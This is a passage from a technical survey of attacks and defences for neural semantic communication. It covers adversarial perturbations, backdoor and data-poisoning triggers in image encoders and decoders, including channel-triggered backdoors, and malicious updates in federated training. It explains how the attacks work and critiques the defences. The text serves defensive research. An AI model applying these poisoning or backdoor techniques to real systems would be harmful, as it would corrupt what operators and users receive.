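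The PGD figures suggest that the attack was too weak. PGD leaves DeepSC with less than half the score that FGSM does, yet it does no more damage than FGSM to SignDeepSC. The attacker could not compute gradients through the signature or the shuffling, and Alhaj and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffling may hide gradients. In another test with the same stated settings, they report a BLEU of 0.537 under PGD instead of 0.237 and do not explain the difference. If 0.237 is the right figure for the full system, shuffling barely raises the score, which was 0.226 without it.

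Alhaj and colleagues also tested an attacker who can reach the signature channel. Changes of up to 0.1 to the signature signal, combined with the usual attack on the main signal, cut BLEU from 0.238 to 0.050 under PGD. The defence therefore depends on protecting the signature. They suggest encryption or frequency hopping, but encryption alone does not reveal tampering, so the signature would also need authentication.

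### Cleaning every input

Blurring is the simplest way to clean an image. It averages out the fine differences between neighbouring pixels that an attacker's perturbation often depends on, but keeps larger shapes. Du and colleagues altered a picture of a baseball player until a semantic encoder gave it almost the same features as a picture of a snowy mountain (similarity 0.987). Blurring both pictures reduced the similarity to 0.78 and required no retraining.

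This result comes from one pair of pictures. It does not show whether a receiver would now recognise the baseball player, because 0.78 may still be much higher than the similarity between an unaltered baseball player and a mountain. It also does not show how much the blur would harm ordinary pictures. Carlini and Wagner tested blurring on many images and found that averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels corrected 80% of adversarial examples that only just fooled the classifier. However, a blur is another layer of arithmetic, so an attacker can include it in the network under attack. When Carlini and Wagner did this, they needed perturbations no larger than before.

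Diffusion models clean an image more thoroughly. Such a model learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, so the defender first adds noise on purpose:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\gamma}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\gamma}\,n.$$

Here $x'$ is the suspect picture and $n$ is random noise of variance 1. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8 brightness levels has a size of 0.063. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.9 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large, which masks most of the perturbation. The model then removes the noise step by step. *NADD* (2026) explains that too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much can turn the picture into one of a different class. It proposes a framework to improve this trade-off.

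*Towards Secure Semantic Transmission In the Era of GenAI* (2025) applies diffusion models to jamming and eavesdropping in semantic communication, with supporting case studies. Fallahreyhani and colleagues compare published defences and list a diffusion cleaner that handles doctored source images but not radio attacks. SecDiff uses diffusion to fill in jammed frequencies and correct the channel estimate. Fallahreyhani and colleagues' own system, TwinViT-DeepJSCC, combines prevention at the transmitter with correction at the receiver. Using both makes sense because the receiver can clean only the features it gets. If the encoder misinterprets the scene, it may never send the right features, and a diffusion model can still produce a convincing picture from the wrong ones.

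### Features altered in transit

Cleaning also fails when the false message looks entirely natural. Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, simulated an attacker between sender and receiver who reads a picture's features and replaces them. The sender and receiver used a standard, publicly available encoder and decoder, and the link carried the features as bits without errors.

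One of their attacks edits the features with a diffusion model, guided by a text prompt such as "A photo of a tiger". The other needs no generative model. The attacker decodes the intercepted features $z$ and uses CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in a comparable form, to measure how far the result is from the prompt. They then change the features step by step to reduce that distance:

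$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta \nabla_z \big(1 - \cos(e_{\text{picture}}, e_{\text{text}})\big).$$

The vectors $e$ are CLIP's representations of the decoded picture and the prompt, and $\eta$ is the step size. The second attack produced recognisable dogs and tigers with four image encoders. Xi and Zhu show only example pictures of these results and report no success rate. They say the altered features keep their normal statistics and are hard to detect, but they did not run a detector.

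The threat is still plausible, because a well-made false message contains no unusual noise and decodes to a realistic picture. A detector would need outside evidence, such as the previous frame, another camera or a separate description from the sender. In this setting, message authentication is a much better defence. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the transmitted bits, and the receiver recomputes it. An attacker without the key has about one chance in $2^{128}$ of guessing a 128-bit tag for an altered message. If a picture consists of 32 codes of 12 bits each, the tag adds a third to its size, and using one tag for several pictures reduces this overhead.

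Ordinary authentication does not work on a DeepJSCC link that sends features as analogue symbols, because channel noise changes every value and the tag would never match. It also misses changes made before the sender computes the tag, as with the doctored 7 described earlier. A learned detector is most useful in these two cases.

### Attackers who know the detector

Learned detectors have often failed against attackers who prepare for them. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. One detector used a second neural network to separate natural images from adversarial ones, and it caught 98% of ordinary attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the original classifier to form a single classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial", and attacked that. Every attempt succeeded, and the average perturbation size was 2.31, compared with 2.05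 without the detector. Another detector measured how closely an image's features resembled those of training images in the same class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical by this measure than the original images.

The strongest detector randomly switched off parts of the network, ran it many times and raised an alarm if the answers varied. The first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The next attack optimised each image against many random versions of the network at once and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this took perturbations about five times larger than before, though they were still too small to see. Testing with only the first attack would have made the detector seem much more secure than it was.

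*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gave a theoretical reason to distrust strong claims about detectors. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly classifies a clean input $x$, and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a classifier that withstands attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector rejects an altered input $x'$, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for an input the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because $x$ itself is close enough. Any other accepted input it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so its label is also correct.

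The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. On a radio link, halving the size of a perturbation cuts its power to a quarter, a drop of about 6 dB. If a receiver reliably detects every attack up to a PSR of −10 dB, then some classifier can withstand every attack up to −16 dB.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. One paper's results, for example, implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that left the best classifier with 30%. This does not prove that the claims are false or that detection is impossible. The search would take far too long for a real neural network, so detection could still be much easier in practice. In message authentication, for instance, checking a tag is quick, but searching all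 similar messages for the one with a valid tag can be infeasible. Tramèr replies that nobody knew how to use extra computation to make learned classifiers more robust, so a detector that implied such a classifier would be a surprising breakthrough. His proof also requires a true measure of distance, so it does not cover some attacks, such as stickers placed on an object.

Some later work has responded to these criticisms. ROME-SC's worst-case test used an attacker trained against its detector, and SignDeepSC was tested against an attack on both of its channels. Each result depends on how good the attack was. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* instead defines the attacker's limits mathematically and uses formal verification to prove that a system withstands any attack within them. The proof does not cover an attacker who uses more power than the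 model allows, but such an attacker is easier for a simple power monitor to catch.

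## Protecting centralised training from poisoned data and backdoors

A detector at the receiver is of limited use if an attacker has already influenced what the model learned. In centralised training, one organisation collects the data and trains the encoder and decoder itself. It can check where the data came from, screen the samples, train the model to ignore triggers, inspect the result and repair it. (Devices that send model updates instead of data raise different problems, which the next section covers.)

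How much inspecting the training data helps depends on the attacker. Someone who contributes data can only poison samples, but a contractor who trains the model for a buyer can change the samples, the loss and the simulated channel, then hand over a clean dataset for inspection. Only inspecting and repairing the model itself can help against such a contractor.

### The backdoors to plan for

*Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (2022) introduced backdoor attacks to semantic communication. The attacker adds a trigger to some training samples and changes their labels. The backdoor worked better at higher SNR and with more channel uses, so improving the link also helps the attacker.

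Zhou, Hu and Qian (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Semantic-Symbol Reconstruction in Semantic Communications*, extended the attack from labels to whole pictures. Their attacker puts a small square in the corner of some training pictures and trains the decoder to return a handwritten 5 for them. In simulations over a Gaussian channel, the trained system returned a 5 when it saw the square and otherwise worked normally. On CIFAR-10, at the stronger of two compression settings, poisoning 1% of the samples was not enough, and the false picture came back with a PSNR of only 13.8 dB. At 10% it came back at 30.0 dB, and clean pictures lost only another 0.3 dB.

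Later attacks don't use a visible square as the trigger. *CSBA* (2024), designed for connected vehicles, is triggered by an ordinary object of a chosen kind in the picture, which the decoder removes while leaving the rest unchanged. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, so checking them doesn't reveal the attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that alter the pictures with adversarial perturbations or image generators.

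Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning*, trained a network to generate a faint trigger for each picture. The attacker adds the trigger at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% strength, and each strength makes the decoder return a different false picture. In simulations on five semantic systems and four image datasets, the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time at an SNR of 25 dB. The stated poisoning rate is 20%, but the method makes four poisoned copies of each selected picture, one for each strength, so poisoned samples make up 44% of the combined training data. A contractor could poison that much of the data, but someone who supplies only part of it usually could not.

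In *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the radio channel as the trigger, leaving the source picture unchanged. During training, the attacker passes part of each batch through a channel with a particular noise level or type of fading, and trains the decoder to return a false picture in those conditions. On CIFAR-10, with normal operation at 15 dB and the trigger at −15 dB, the attack succeeded on every test image. A classifier given the normal reconstructions lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy on any of three datasets.

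An attacker can activate the noise trigger by jamming, but lowering the signal-to-noise ratio to −15 dB takes about 32 times the signal's power. A jammer that strong could block the link without a backdoor, but the backdoor also lets the attacker replace the lost picture with a convincing false one. The fading trigger needs no action from the attacker, because it can activate when a vehicle drives from an open road into a dense city.

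The defences below are in the order in which an engineer would use them.

| Defence | Needs trusted clean data? | What it assumes about the backdoor | An attack that strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, one stored copy per picture | No | The attacker changes files after collection | Clean-label samples from an approved supplier |
| Discarding repeated targets | No | Many samples share one target | Slightly different copies of the target |
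| Distance from normal features | Yes | The trigger makes features unusual | A trigger that imitates another picture's features |
| Trigger-aware training | Yes, for correct labels | The trigger resembles those used in training | A different kind of waveform |
| Trigger reconstruction | No, but needs sample inputs | One small patch works on every input | Triggers made for each picture, or natural objects |
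| Noise titration | No, but needs a trained classifier | A certain noise level activates it | A fading trigger |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | The backdoor has its own neurons | A channel trigger that shares neurons with normal decoding |
| Median-based pruning | No, if under half the data is poisoned | The backdoor is in the encoder | A channel trigger |
| Semantic smoothing | No | The trigger is faint | A large patch, a natural object or a channel trigger |

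### Checking where the data came from

A provenance record lists each file's source and every later change, with a cryptographic hash that reveals any unrecorded edit. It should cover pre-trained weights as well as data. Abbasi and colleagues describe attackers who publish a backdoored encoder so that models built on it inherit the backdoor, and others who change a single bit in a deployed model's memory. Screening the training data would not reveal either attack. Provenance records do not show whether a picture is harmless, but if a supplier turns out to be hostile, the engineer can use them to remove everything from that supplier and retrain.

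Picture reconstruction has an advantage over classification here, because the correct output is the input itself. If the engineer stores each picture once and uses that copy as both input and target, the attacker has no separate target to replace. Zhou and colleagues describe systems in which the transmitter holds the inputs and the receiver holds the targets, which gives an attacker the chance to make them disagree. They propose a U-shaped training layout to prevent this:

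1. The transmitter holds both the inputs and the targets. It encodes an input and sends it over the channel.
2. The receiver runs most of the decoder and returns the intermediate result over an error-free link.
3. The transmitter finishes the calculation, compares the output with the target and sends gradients back so that the receiver can update its weights.

The layout adds traffic in both directions during training but none afterwards. It does not help if the attacker can write to the transmitter's storage. Zhou and colleagues simulated only their other two defences.

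If the inputs and targets have to stay in separate files, comparing each input directly with its target may be enough. For example, a white square of 3 × 3 pixels used as a trigger on an MNIST digit changes 9 of 784 pixels, so the mean squared error between the input and an unaltered target is at most 0.011. Two different digits typically differ by about ten times as much, so a replaced target is easy to spot. The comparison should also check small regions, because removing a 20 × 20 pixel road sign from a 224 × 224 pixel picture changes less than 1% of the pixels and barely affects the average error. Neither a single stored copy nor a comparison works when the target is a label, because the label has to come from a source other than the input.

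### Screening the samples

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious samples before training. For reconstruction tasks, the simplest method is to discard duplicates. Zhou, Hu and Qian point out in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks on Semantic Symbols in Semantic Communications* that an attacker has to repeat the false target many times for the model to learn it. Removing duplicates from a clean dataset does little harm.

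The same paper shows that an attacker can respond by adding different random noise to each copy of the target, so that the copies are no longer equal. Because the noise averages to zero, it does not change the expected direction of a training step. But to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the method adds no noise to pixels already at either limit. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, and that area stays identical in every copy. A duplicate check that compares the black areas should still find the copies, although it would be less reliable on colour photographs, which have few pixels at the limits.

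Anomaly detection in feature space looks at the inputs instead. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems*, start with an encoder trained on trusted data and use it to check new samples before retraining. They average the feature vectors of the trusted pictures to get $\mu$, and score each new vector $v$ by its Mahalanobis distance from that average:

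$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the trusted features vary. A shift of two units adds little to the distance in a direction where ordinary pictures vary by five, but a lot where they vary by 0.1. A sample whose distance exceeds a threshold counts as poisoned. Wei and colleagues tried three thresholds: the largest distance among the trusted samples, twice the average distance, and a chosen percentile.

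They set aside 10,000 MNIST images as trusted data. They made poisoned samples by watermarking images of the digit 4 and labelling them as 1, at stated poisoning rates from 5% to 50%. They report recall (the share of poisoned samples caught) and accuracy over all samples. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from those two figures.

| Threshold | Stated poisoning rate | Poisoned samples caught | Overall accuracy | Clean samples wrongly removed |
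|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 5% | 100% | 96.46% | about 3.7% |
| Largest trusted distance | 5% | 79.54% | 99.13% | about 0 |
| Largest trusted distance | 10% | 78.6% | 98.28% | about 0 |
| 98th percentile | 10% | 100% | 99.06% | about 1% |

The 98th percentile gives the best result. A 1% false-alarm rate would be troublesome on a live video link, but here it removes only 600 of 60,000 pictures. Those pictures are the unusual ones, though, so the model may get worse at reading untidy handwriting.

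The stated poisoning rates cannot all be shares of the training data. At a stated rate of 30%, the largest-distance threshold caught 79.1% of the poisoned samples. If 30% of all samples were poisoned, the missed ones would make the error rate at least 6.3%, but the reported accuracy is above 97.68%, which puts the error rate below 2.32%. These figures are consistent only if at most about 11% of the samples were poisoned. Only 4s carried the watermark, and about a tenth of MNIST digits are 4s, so the stated rate may be a share of something else. The results are therefore evidence about detection when one digit is lightly poisoned, not when half the dataset is poisoned.

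The detector also measures every sample's distance from a single average for all ten digits. A poisoned 4 can lie far from other 4s and still be no further from the overall average than a normal 7. Computing a separate average for each class would be an easy improvement.

Wei and colleagues tested one watermark and name other trigger patterns as future work. The trigger in Zhou and colleagues' second paper would be a harder test. The attacker adjusts a faint pattern until the features of a triggered picture resemble those of the false target, retrains the model on pictures with that pattern, and repeats both steps. If the target is an ordinary picture, the triggered features should look ordinary too. Using a separate average for each class might not help, because the features would match the false label.

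### Poisoning the shared knowledge base

A false entry in a shared knowledge base can do harm without any retraining, because the encoder and decoder may use it as soon as they synchronise. If someone changes the stored location of a loading bay, for example, the transmitter can correctly leave the address out of its message and the receiver will fill in the wrong one. Every sample and weight may be clean. (Yang and colleagues also write of attacking "shared knowledge", but they mean the trained weights, which nobody can correct by editing an entry.)

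Access control and provenance records protect against false facts better than checking distance in feature space, where a wrong address looks much like a right one. Each knowledge-base entry can carry a signature, a source and a version number, and both ends can refuse to decode a message if their versions differ. The operator can hold important changes until a second source confirms them. The operator should also keep old versions, because deleting a false entry undoes the damage only if no model has trained on it.

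Combining checks from different layers makes alarms more reliable. Suppose one check examines recent changes to the knowledge base and another compares decoded messages with a separate sensor's readings. If each is as accurate as the detector in the earlier base-rate example, and attacks are as rare, fewer than 1% of either check's alarms are correct. If the system raises an alarm only when both checks fire, and their errors are independent, 47% of alarms are correct and the system still catches 90% of attacked frames. In practice the errors would be partly related, because an event such as a road closure could both prompt many changes to the knowledge base and cause errors in the sensor's readings.

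### Training the model to ignore triggers

Some engineers extend adversarial training to backdoors. Meng and colleagues list one such method, Poison Immunity, which creates poisoned samples during training so that the model learns to recognise them. They note that it may slow training and convergence.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, apply the idea to a radio trigger. Two transmitters send CIFAR-10 images at the same time to one receiver, which reconstructs and classifies both. The receiver gets

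$$y = h_1x_1 + h_2x_2 + h_tx_t + n,$$

where $x_t$ is the attacker's trigger, a fixed pattern of 100 complex numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In some training updates, the attacker transmits the trigger and changes the second transmitter's label to class 0. The first transmitter's labels stay correct, as do the pictures that the receiver should reconstruct.

In simulations at an SNR of 20 dB, the attack success rate for the second transmitter was high over a wide range of trigger powers and poisoning rates, and it fell as either decreased. For the first transmitter, it stayed near 0.1, the level of random guessing. Without the trigger, accuracy dropped by an average of only 0.07% and PSNR by 0.12 dB across both transmitters and all settings. Sagduyu and colleagues call the system "relatively robust" based on these averages, which measure how well the backdoor is concealed rather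 than how well the system resists it.

The defence adds training updates in which a trigger is present but all labels and pictures are correct. Afterwards, the attack success rate for the second transmitter was close to 0.1 at every trigger power and poisoning rate tested. Accuracy was 0.32% higher than in the system that was never attacked, and PSNR was 1.01 dB higher. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that the extra training helps the receiver generalise. A fairer baseline would get the same number of updates, with ordinary noise in place of the triggers.

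As described, the defender does not know the attacker's exact trigger and trains on independently generated ones. If the defender draws a new Gaussian pattern for every update, the pattern is statistically the same as extra channel noise, so the defence amounts to training on noisier signals. It is doubtful that this would remove the backdoor, because the reported attack success rate fell to near guessing when the trigger arrived with a different time offset from the one used in training. A shifted random pattern has almost nothing in common with the original, so the decoder had evidently learned one specific pattern. Training it on unrelated patterns with correct labels would do little to undo that.

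One possible explanation is that the defender's patterns were closer to the attacker's than the description suggests. The paper also says that defence training uses "the same trigger injection process". If the pattern itself was the same, some updates would pair it with class 0 and others with the correct label, and the decoder would learn the more common pairing. Repeating the experiment with separately generated patterns, and confirming that they differ, would show whether this explanation is right.

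Sagduyu and colleagues report no test with another family of waveforms, so there is no evidence yet that the protection works against other triggers. A simple first test would use a pulse, which puts all the trigger's energy into one of the 100 symbols. That symbol would have ten times the average amplitude, which would almost never happen with a Gaussian pattern. A recorded signal from a genuine class 0 image would be even harder to defend against, because the receiver cannot learn to ignore such signals without also ignoring real messages. In both tests, the attacker should plant the backdoor with the new waveform while the defender trains only on Gaussian patterns.

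Simpler protections may work too. To create the backdoor, the attacker must change the labels as well as transmit a trigger during training, and provenance checks can detect the changed labels. The trigger can also be conspicuous. In one reported test it has a tenth of the signal's power, which is ten times the noise power at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Timing is less of an obstacle to the attacker. After training with random timing offsets over a range of 10 symbols, the attack kept 91.52% of the success it had with perfect timing.

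### Inspecting the finished model

Trigger reconstruction searches for an input pattern that activates a backdoor. For a classifier, the engineer looks for the smallest patch that sends every picture to a given class, and repeats this for each class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is suspect. A system that returns pictures has no list of classes to try, so Zhou and colleagues use a different sign. When the trigger is present, the encoder discards the rest of the picture, and different pictures end up with similar features. With $E$ for the encoder, $\Delta$ for the trigger pattern and $m$ for the share of each original pixel that remains, they search for

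$$\min_{m,\Delta} \sum_{k \ne j} \big\|E(s'_k) - E(s'_j)\big\|^2 + \lambda\|1-m\|, \qquad s' = m\,s + (1-m)\,\Delta.$$

The first term makes the features alike, and the second keeps the patch small. The published formula penalises $m$ instead of $1-m$, which is probably a misprint, because the best solution would then be to replace every picture entirely with $\Delta$. On MNIST, the recovered pattern activated the backdoor, but the paper shows one example and reports no success rate.

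The search for a trigger assumes that one patch works on every picture. Abbasi and colleagues report that such tools are effective against reusable patches but have difficulty with triggers that depend on the input, such as Yang and colleagues'. If the trigger is a natural object, there is no added pattern to recover. The search also misses triggers that are channel conditions, because it only examines pictures.

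For channel triggers, Wan and colleagues propose noise titration, in which the engineer feeds the decoder pure Gaussian noise, raises its strength step by step, and passes the outputs to an image classifier. A clean decoder returns shapeless images, but a backdoored one returns the attacker's image once the noise is strong enough. The share of outputs that the classifier recognises with more than 80% confidence then rises sharply. The test needs neither source images nor access to the weights.

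Titration exposed Wan and colleagues' noise trigger, but with Gaussian noise alone it would probably miss a backdoor that responds to Rayleigh fading. When they tested such a backdoor on a plain Gaussian channel, its attack success rate stayed below 10% across many noise levels, which they present as evidence of stealth.

A buyer can cover more cases by testing the model on every channel type and SNR it may encounter in use. If different source pictures produce the same clear output, the model probably has a backdoor. This test would immediately expose a trigger that responds to ordinary Rayleigh fading. Such a backdoor can also lower the quality of clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the Rayleigh-triggered model returned them at 39.28 dB, compared with 43.26 dB for an unattacked model, though a buyer would need a comparable model to notice the gap. The receiver can also refuse to decode when the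 SNR is below its specified range, which blocks a trigger at −15 dB without having to detect it. An attacker could respond by using a narrow combination of fading and noise within the normal range as the trigger.

### Repairing the model

Fine-pruning removes a backdoor in two steps. The engineer runs trusted clean data through the network and deletes the neurons that stay inactive, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. The engineer then trains the remaining network briefly on clean data to recover lost quality.

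Zhou and colleagues designed a version that needs neither trusted data nor retraining:

1. Run training pictures through the encoder and record how strongly each feature map responds to each picture.
2. Take each map's median response. If less than half the data is poisoned, the median mostly reflects clean pictures, so a map that responds mainly to the trigger has a low one.
3. Remove the maps with the lowest medians, but leave the first layer alone to protect quality.
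4. Repeat with different amounts of pruning and measure how much each picture's features change. Treat the 2% that change most as examples of poisoned data and the 2% that change least as clean, and use them to sort the rest into two groups.
5. Plot the change in the suspected poisoned group against the amount of pruning. The features change quickly until the backdoor is gone and slowly afterwards, so choose the bend in the curve.

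At this bend, clean pictures lost 2.224% of their quality on MNIST and 2.148% on CIFAR-10. Pictures with the trigger recovered to 67.791% of normal quality on MNIST and 99.979% on CIFAR-10. If these are percentages of PSNR in decibels, an MNIST digit that normally comes back at about 27 dB would come back at 18 dB, with roughly seven times the error. The false 5 is gone, but the right digit is badly degraded.

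The method prunes only the encoder, which suits a trigger in the source picture. It is unlikely to remove a channel trigger, because that takes effect after encoding and the decoder has to recognise it. Wan and colleagues say pruning the decoder carries a different risk, since the neurons that respond to the trigger may also help the decoder cope with ordinary noise and fading. They did not test this. When they pruned up to 40% of the model's weights and stored the rest at lower precision, the attack success rate stayed near 100%. However, they removed the smallest weights, as engineers do to shrink a model, rather than the neurons that stay inactive on clean data.

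When the owner cannot change the model, another option is to disturb the trigger in each incoming picture. Yang and colleagues' semantic smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$ to every pixel and averages the outputs:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

In their simulations, this cut the success rate of their own attack from over 99% to below 1% at an SNR of 25 dB, and PSNR fell by less than 0.5 dB.

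The defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that with added noise, a clean picture avoids the attacker's targets with probability at least $p_0$. Then no trigger with a total (Euclidean) size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_0)$$

can make a false target the most likely result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $p_0 = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.58. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is a change of fewer than 3 of 255 brightness levels. A white 3 × 3 square on a black background has a size of 3, far outside the guarantee. The calculation also requires a list of the attacker's false pictures. Yang and colleagues have one because they planted the backdoor, but a real defender would not.

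The small reported drop in picture quality is hard to explain. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ adds a mean squared error of 0.0625 to the source picture. On MNIST with the basic system, PSNR fell only from 36.47 to 36.19 dB, an increase in error of about 0.000015. If the system passes the noise through, the receiver would have to average about 4,000 outputs to remove that much of it, and each would need its own transmission. A network that filters out noise would need fewer, but the training loss does not reward this. The reported processing time of one to two milliseconds per picture is also too short for thousands of passes.

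Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the output's similarity to a false target exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold three standard deviations below the average similarity of ordinary outputs to that target, so nearly every ordinary output would count as a successful attack. They presumably meant three standard deviations above the average, but anyone reproducing the drop in attack success to below 1% would first need to confirm which threshold was used.

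## Combining updates from untrusted devices in federated training

Federated training leaves the data on phones, vehicles or sensors, so nobody at the centre can screen the samples. A round of training has three steps:

1. The server sends the current weights $w$ to a group of devices.
2. Each device trains the model briefly on its own data and returns the change in the weights, $\Delta_i$.
3. The server combines the changes and adds the result to $w$.

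The standard way to combine them is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w' = w + \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\,\Delta_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of training samples on device $i$, and $m$ is the total.

In *Semantic Communication via Federated Learning with Knowledge-Enhanced Networks and Privacy*, Touati and de Lamare (2026) trained a semantic system across several devices that did not share their data or knowledge graphs. In simulations over Gaussian and Rayleigh channels, federated training outperformed both single-device and centralized training at every SNR, especially at low SNR. They attribute this to averaging, which reduces noise. Averaging cancels independent errors but not a change that malicious devices coordinate. If a tenth of the devices are malicious, a tenth of their change enters the model, regardless of the size of the group.

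### How one device can control the average

Suppose seven devices have equal weight, and the six honest ones return changes that add up to $S$. The seventh can make the average equal any value $T$ by returning $7T - S$. Late in training, the honest changes are small, so an attacker among $n$ equally weighted devices can replace the current model $w$ with its own version $X$ by returning about $n(X - w)$. If the server trusts the sample counts that devices report, the attacker can also increase its weight in the average by overstating its count $m_i$.

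Meng and colleagues describe model replacement as a way to plant a backdoor in a single round. The attacker trains a private copy of the model on samples containing a trigger, then scales up the resulting update enough to survive averaging. Without this scaling, the attacker has to take part in every round, since averaging cancels most of the effect.

Attackers can split a backdoor's trigger across several devices so that each device's update looks less unusual. For example, if the trigger is a pattern of four bars, each of four devices trains on one bar, and the complete pattern later activates the backdoor. Attackers can also add a penalty to their training loss for differing from other updates, which according to Meng and colleagues can defeat detectors that compare the updates' directions. The server can still inspect and repair the finished model, as in centralised training, but it may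 have no trusted data to do this with.

### Rules that limit extreme values

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how much a few devices can affect the combined update. Suppose at most $f$ of the $n$ devices are malicious.

The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately and takes the middle of the proposed changes. If $f$ is less than half of $n$, the result always lies within the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest, with $k$ at least $f$ and $n$ greater than $2k$. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for devices that may send anything at all.)

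Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), compares whole updates. It gives each one a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2.$$

The server then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others. Krum requires $n \ge 2f+3$. Under this condition, at least two of the neighbours in a malicious update's score are honest, because at most $f-1$ of them can be malicious. The malicious update can therefore get a low score only by staying close to those honest neighbours.

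For example, suppose a model has a single weight. Five honest devices propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04, and two malicious devices both send 10. With $n=7$ and $f=2$, Krum's condition just holds, and each update is scored against its three nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores $0^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, the lowest, while an update of 10 scores about 157. In the last column of the table, the malicious devices send 1.2 instead.

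| Rule | Result if both send 10 | Result if both send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.6 | 1.09 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mean after trimming two from each end | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The robust rules work well against the large values. But when the attackers send 1.2, Krum selects their value, because each 1.2 has two identical neighbours and scores only 0.01. The plain mean then comes closest to the honest average. One of the honest devices also sent 1.2, so no rule based only on these numbers could identify which of the three to exclude.

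### Clipping and trusted data

Norm clipping limits the size of each update without discarding any:

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right).$$

With equal weights, $f$ malicious devices can then contribute at most $fC/n$ to the average. In the example, clipping at $C = 1.2$ turns each 10 into 1.2, and the mean falls from 3.6 to 1.09. Clipping stops an attacker from replacing the model in one round, but it does not change the direction of an update. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reported that clipping and a little added noise reduced backdoors without hurting overall performance. They also found that a backdoor's success depended on the share of malicious devices.

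A server with some trusted data can judge the direction too. In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2021, the server trains on a small clean dataset to produce its own update $\Delta_0$. It scales every device's update to the same length as $\Delta_0$ and weights it by

$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big).$$

An update at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the server's gets no weight, and one at 60 degrees gets half the weight of an update in the same direction as the server's.

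The server can also apply each update to a copy of the model and test the copy on trusted data. *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists a method that validates updates on clean data in this way. According to the survey, the amount of validation data limits the method, and malicious participants can undermine it. Like any accuracy test on clean data, this check also misses backdoors.

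FedLol, the aggregation rule in *An Efficient Federated Learning Framework for Training Semantic Communication System* (2023), moves the global model towards local models with low loss. It reconstructed images better than FedAvg and two other methods. But if devices report their own losses, a malicious one can claim a very low loss and gain influence over the global model.

### Small changes in the same direction

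*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits the normal spread of honest updates. The attackers use the devices they control to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the changes to each weight. Those devices then all send the same value, slightly to one side of the mean but close enough that some honest devices are further out on that side.

Suppose a server takes the median of the values that 20 devices send for each parameter, and 8 of the devices are malicious. To form a majority of 11, the attackers need three of the 12 honest values to be higher than theirs. In a normal distribution, a quarter of values lie more than 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the attackers all send the mean plus 0.67 standard deviations. Sorted from lowest to highest, the values are then nine honest, eight malicious and three honest. The tenth and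 eleventh are both malicious, so the median is the value the attackers sent. Baruch and colleagues reported that controlling 20% of the devices was enough to degrade a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%.

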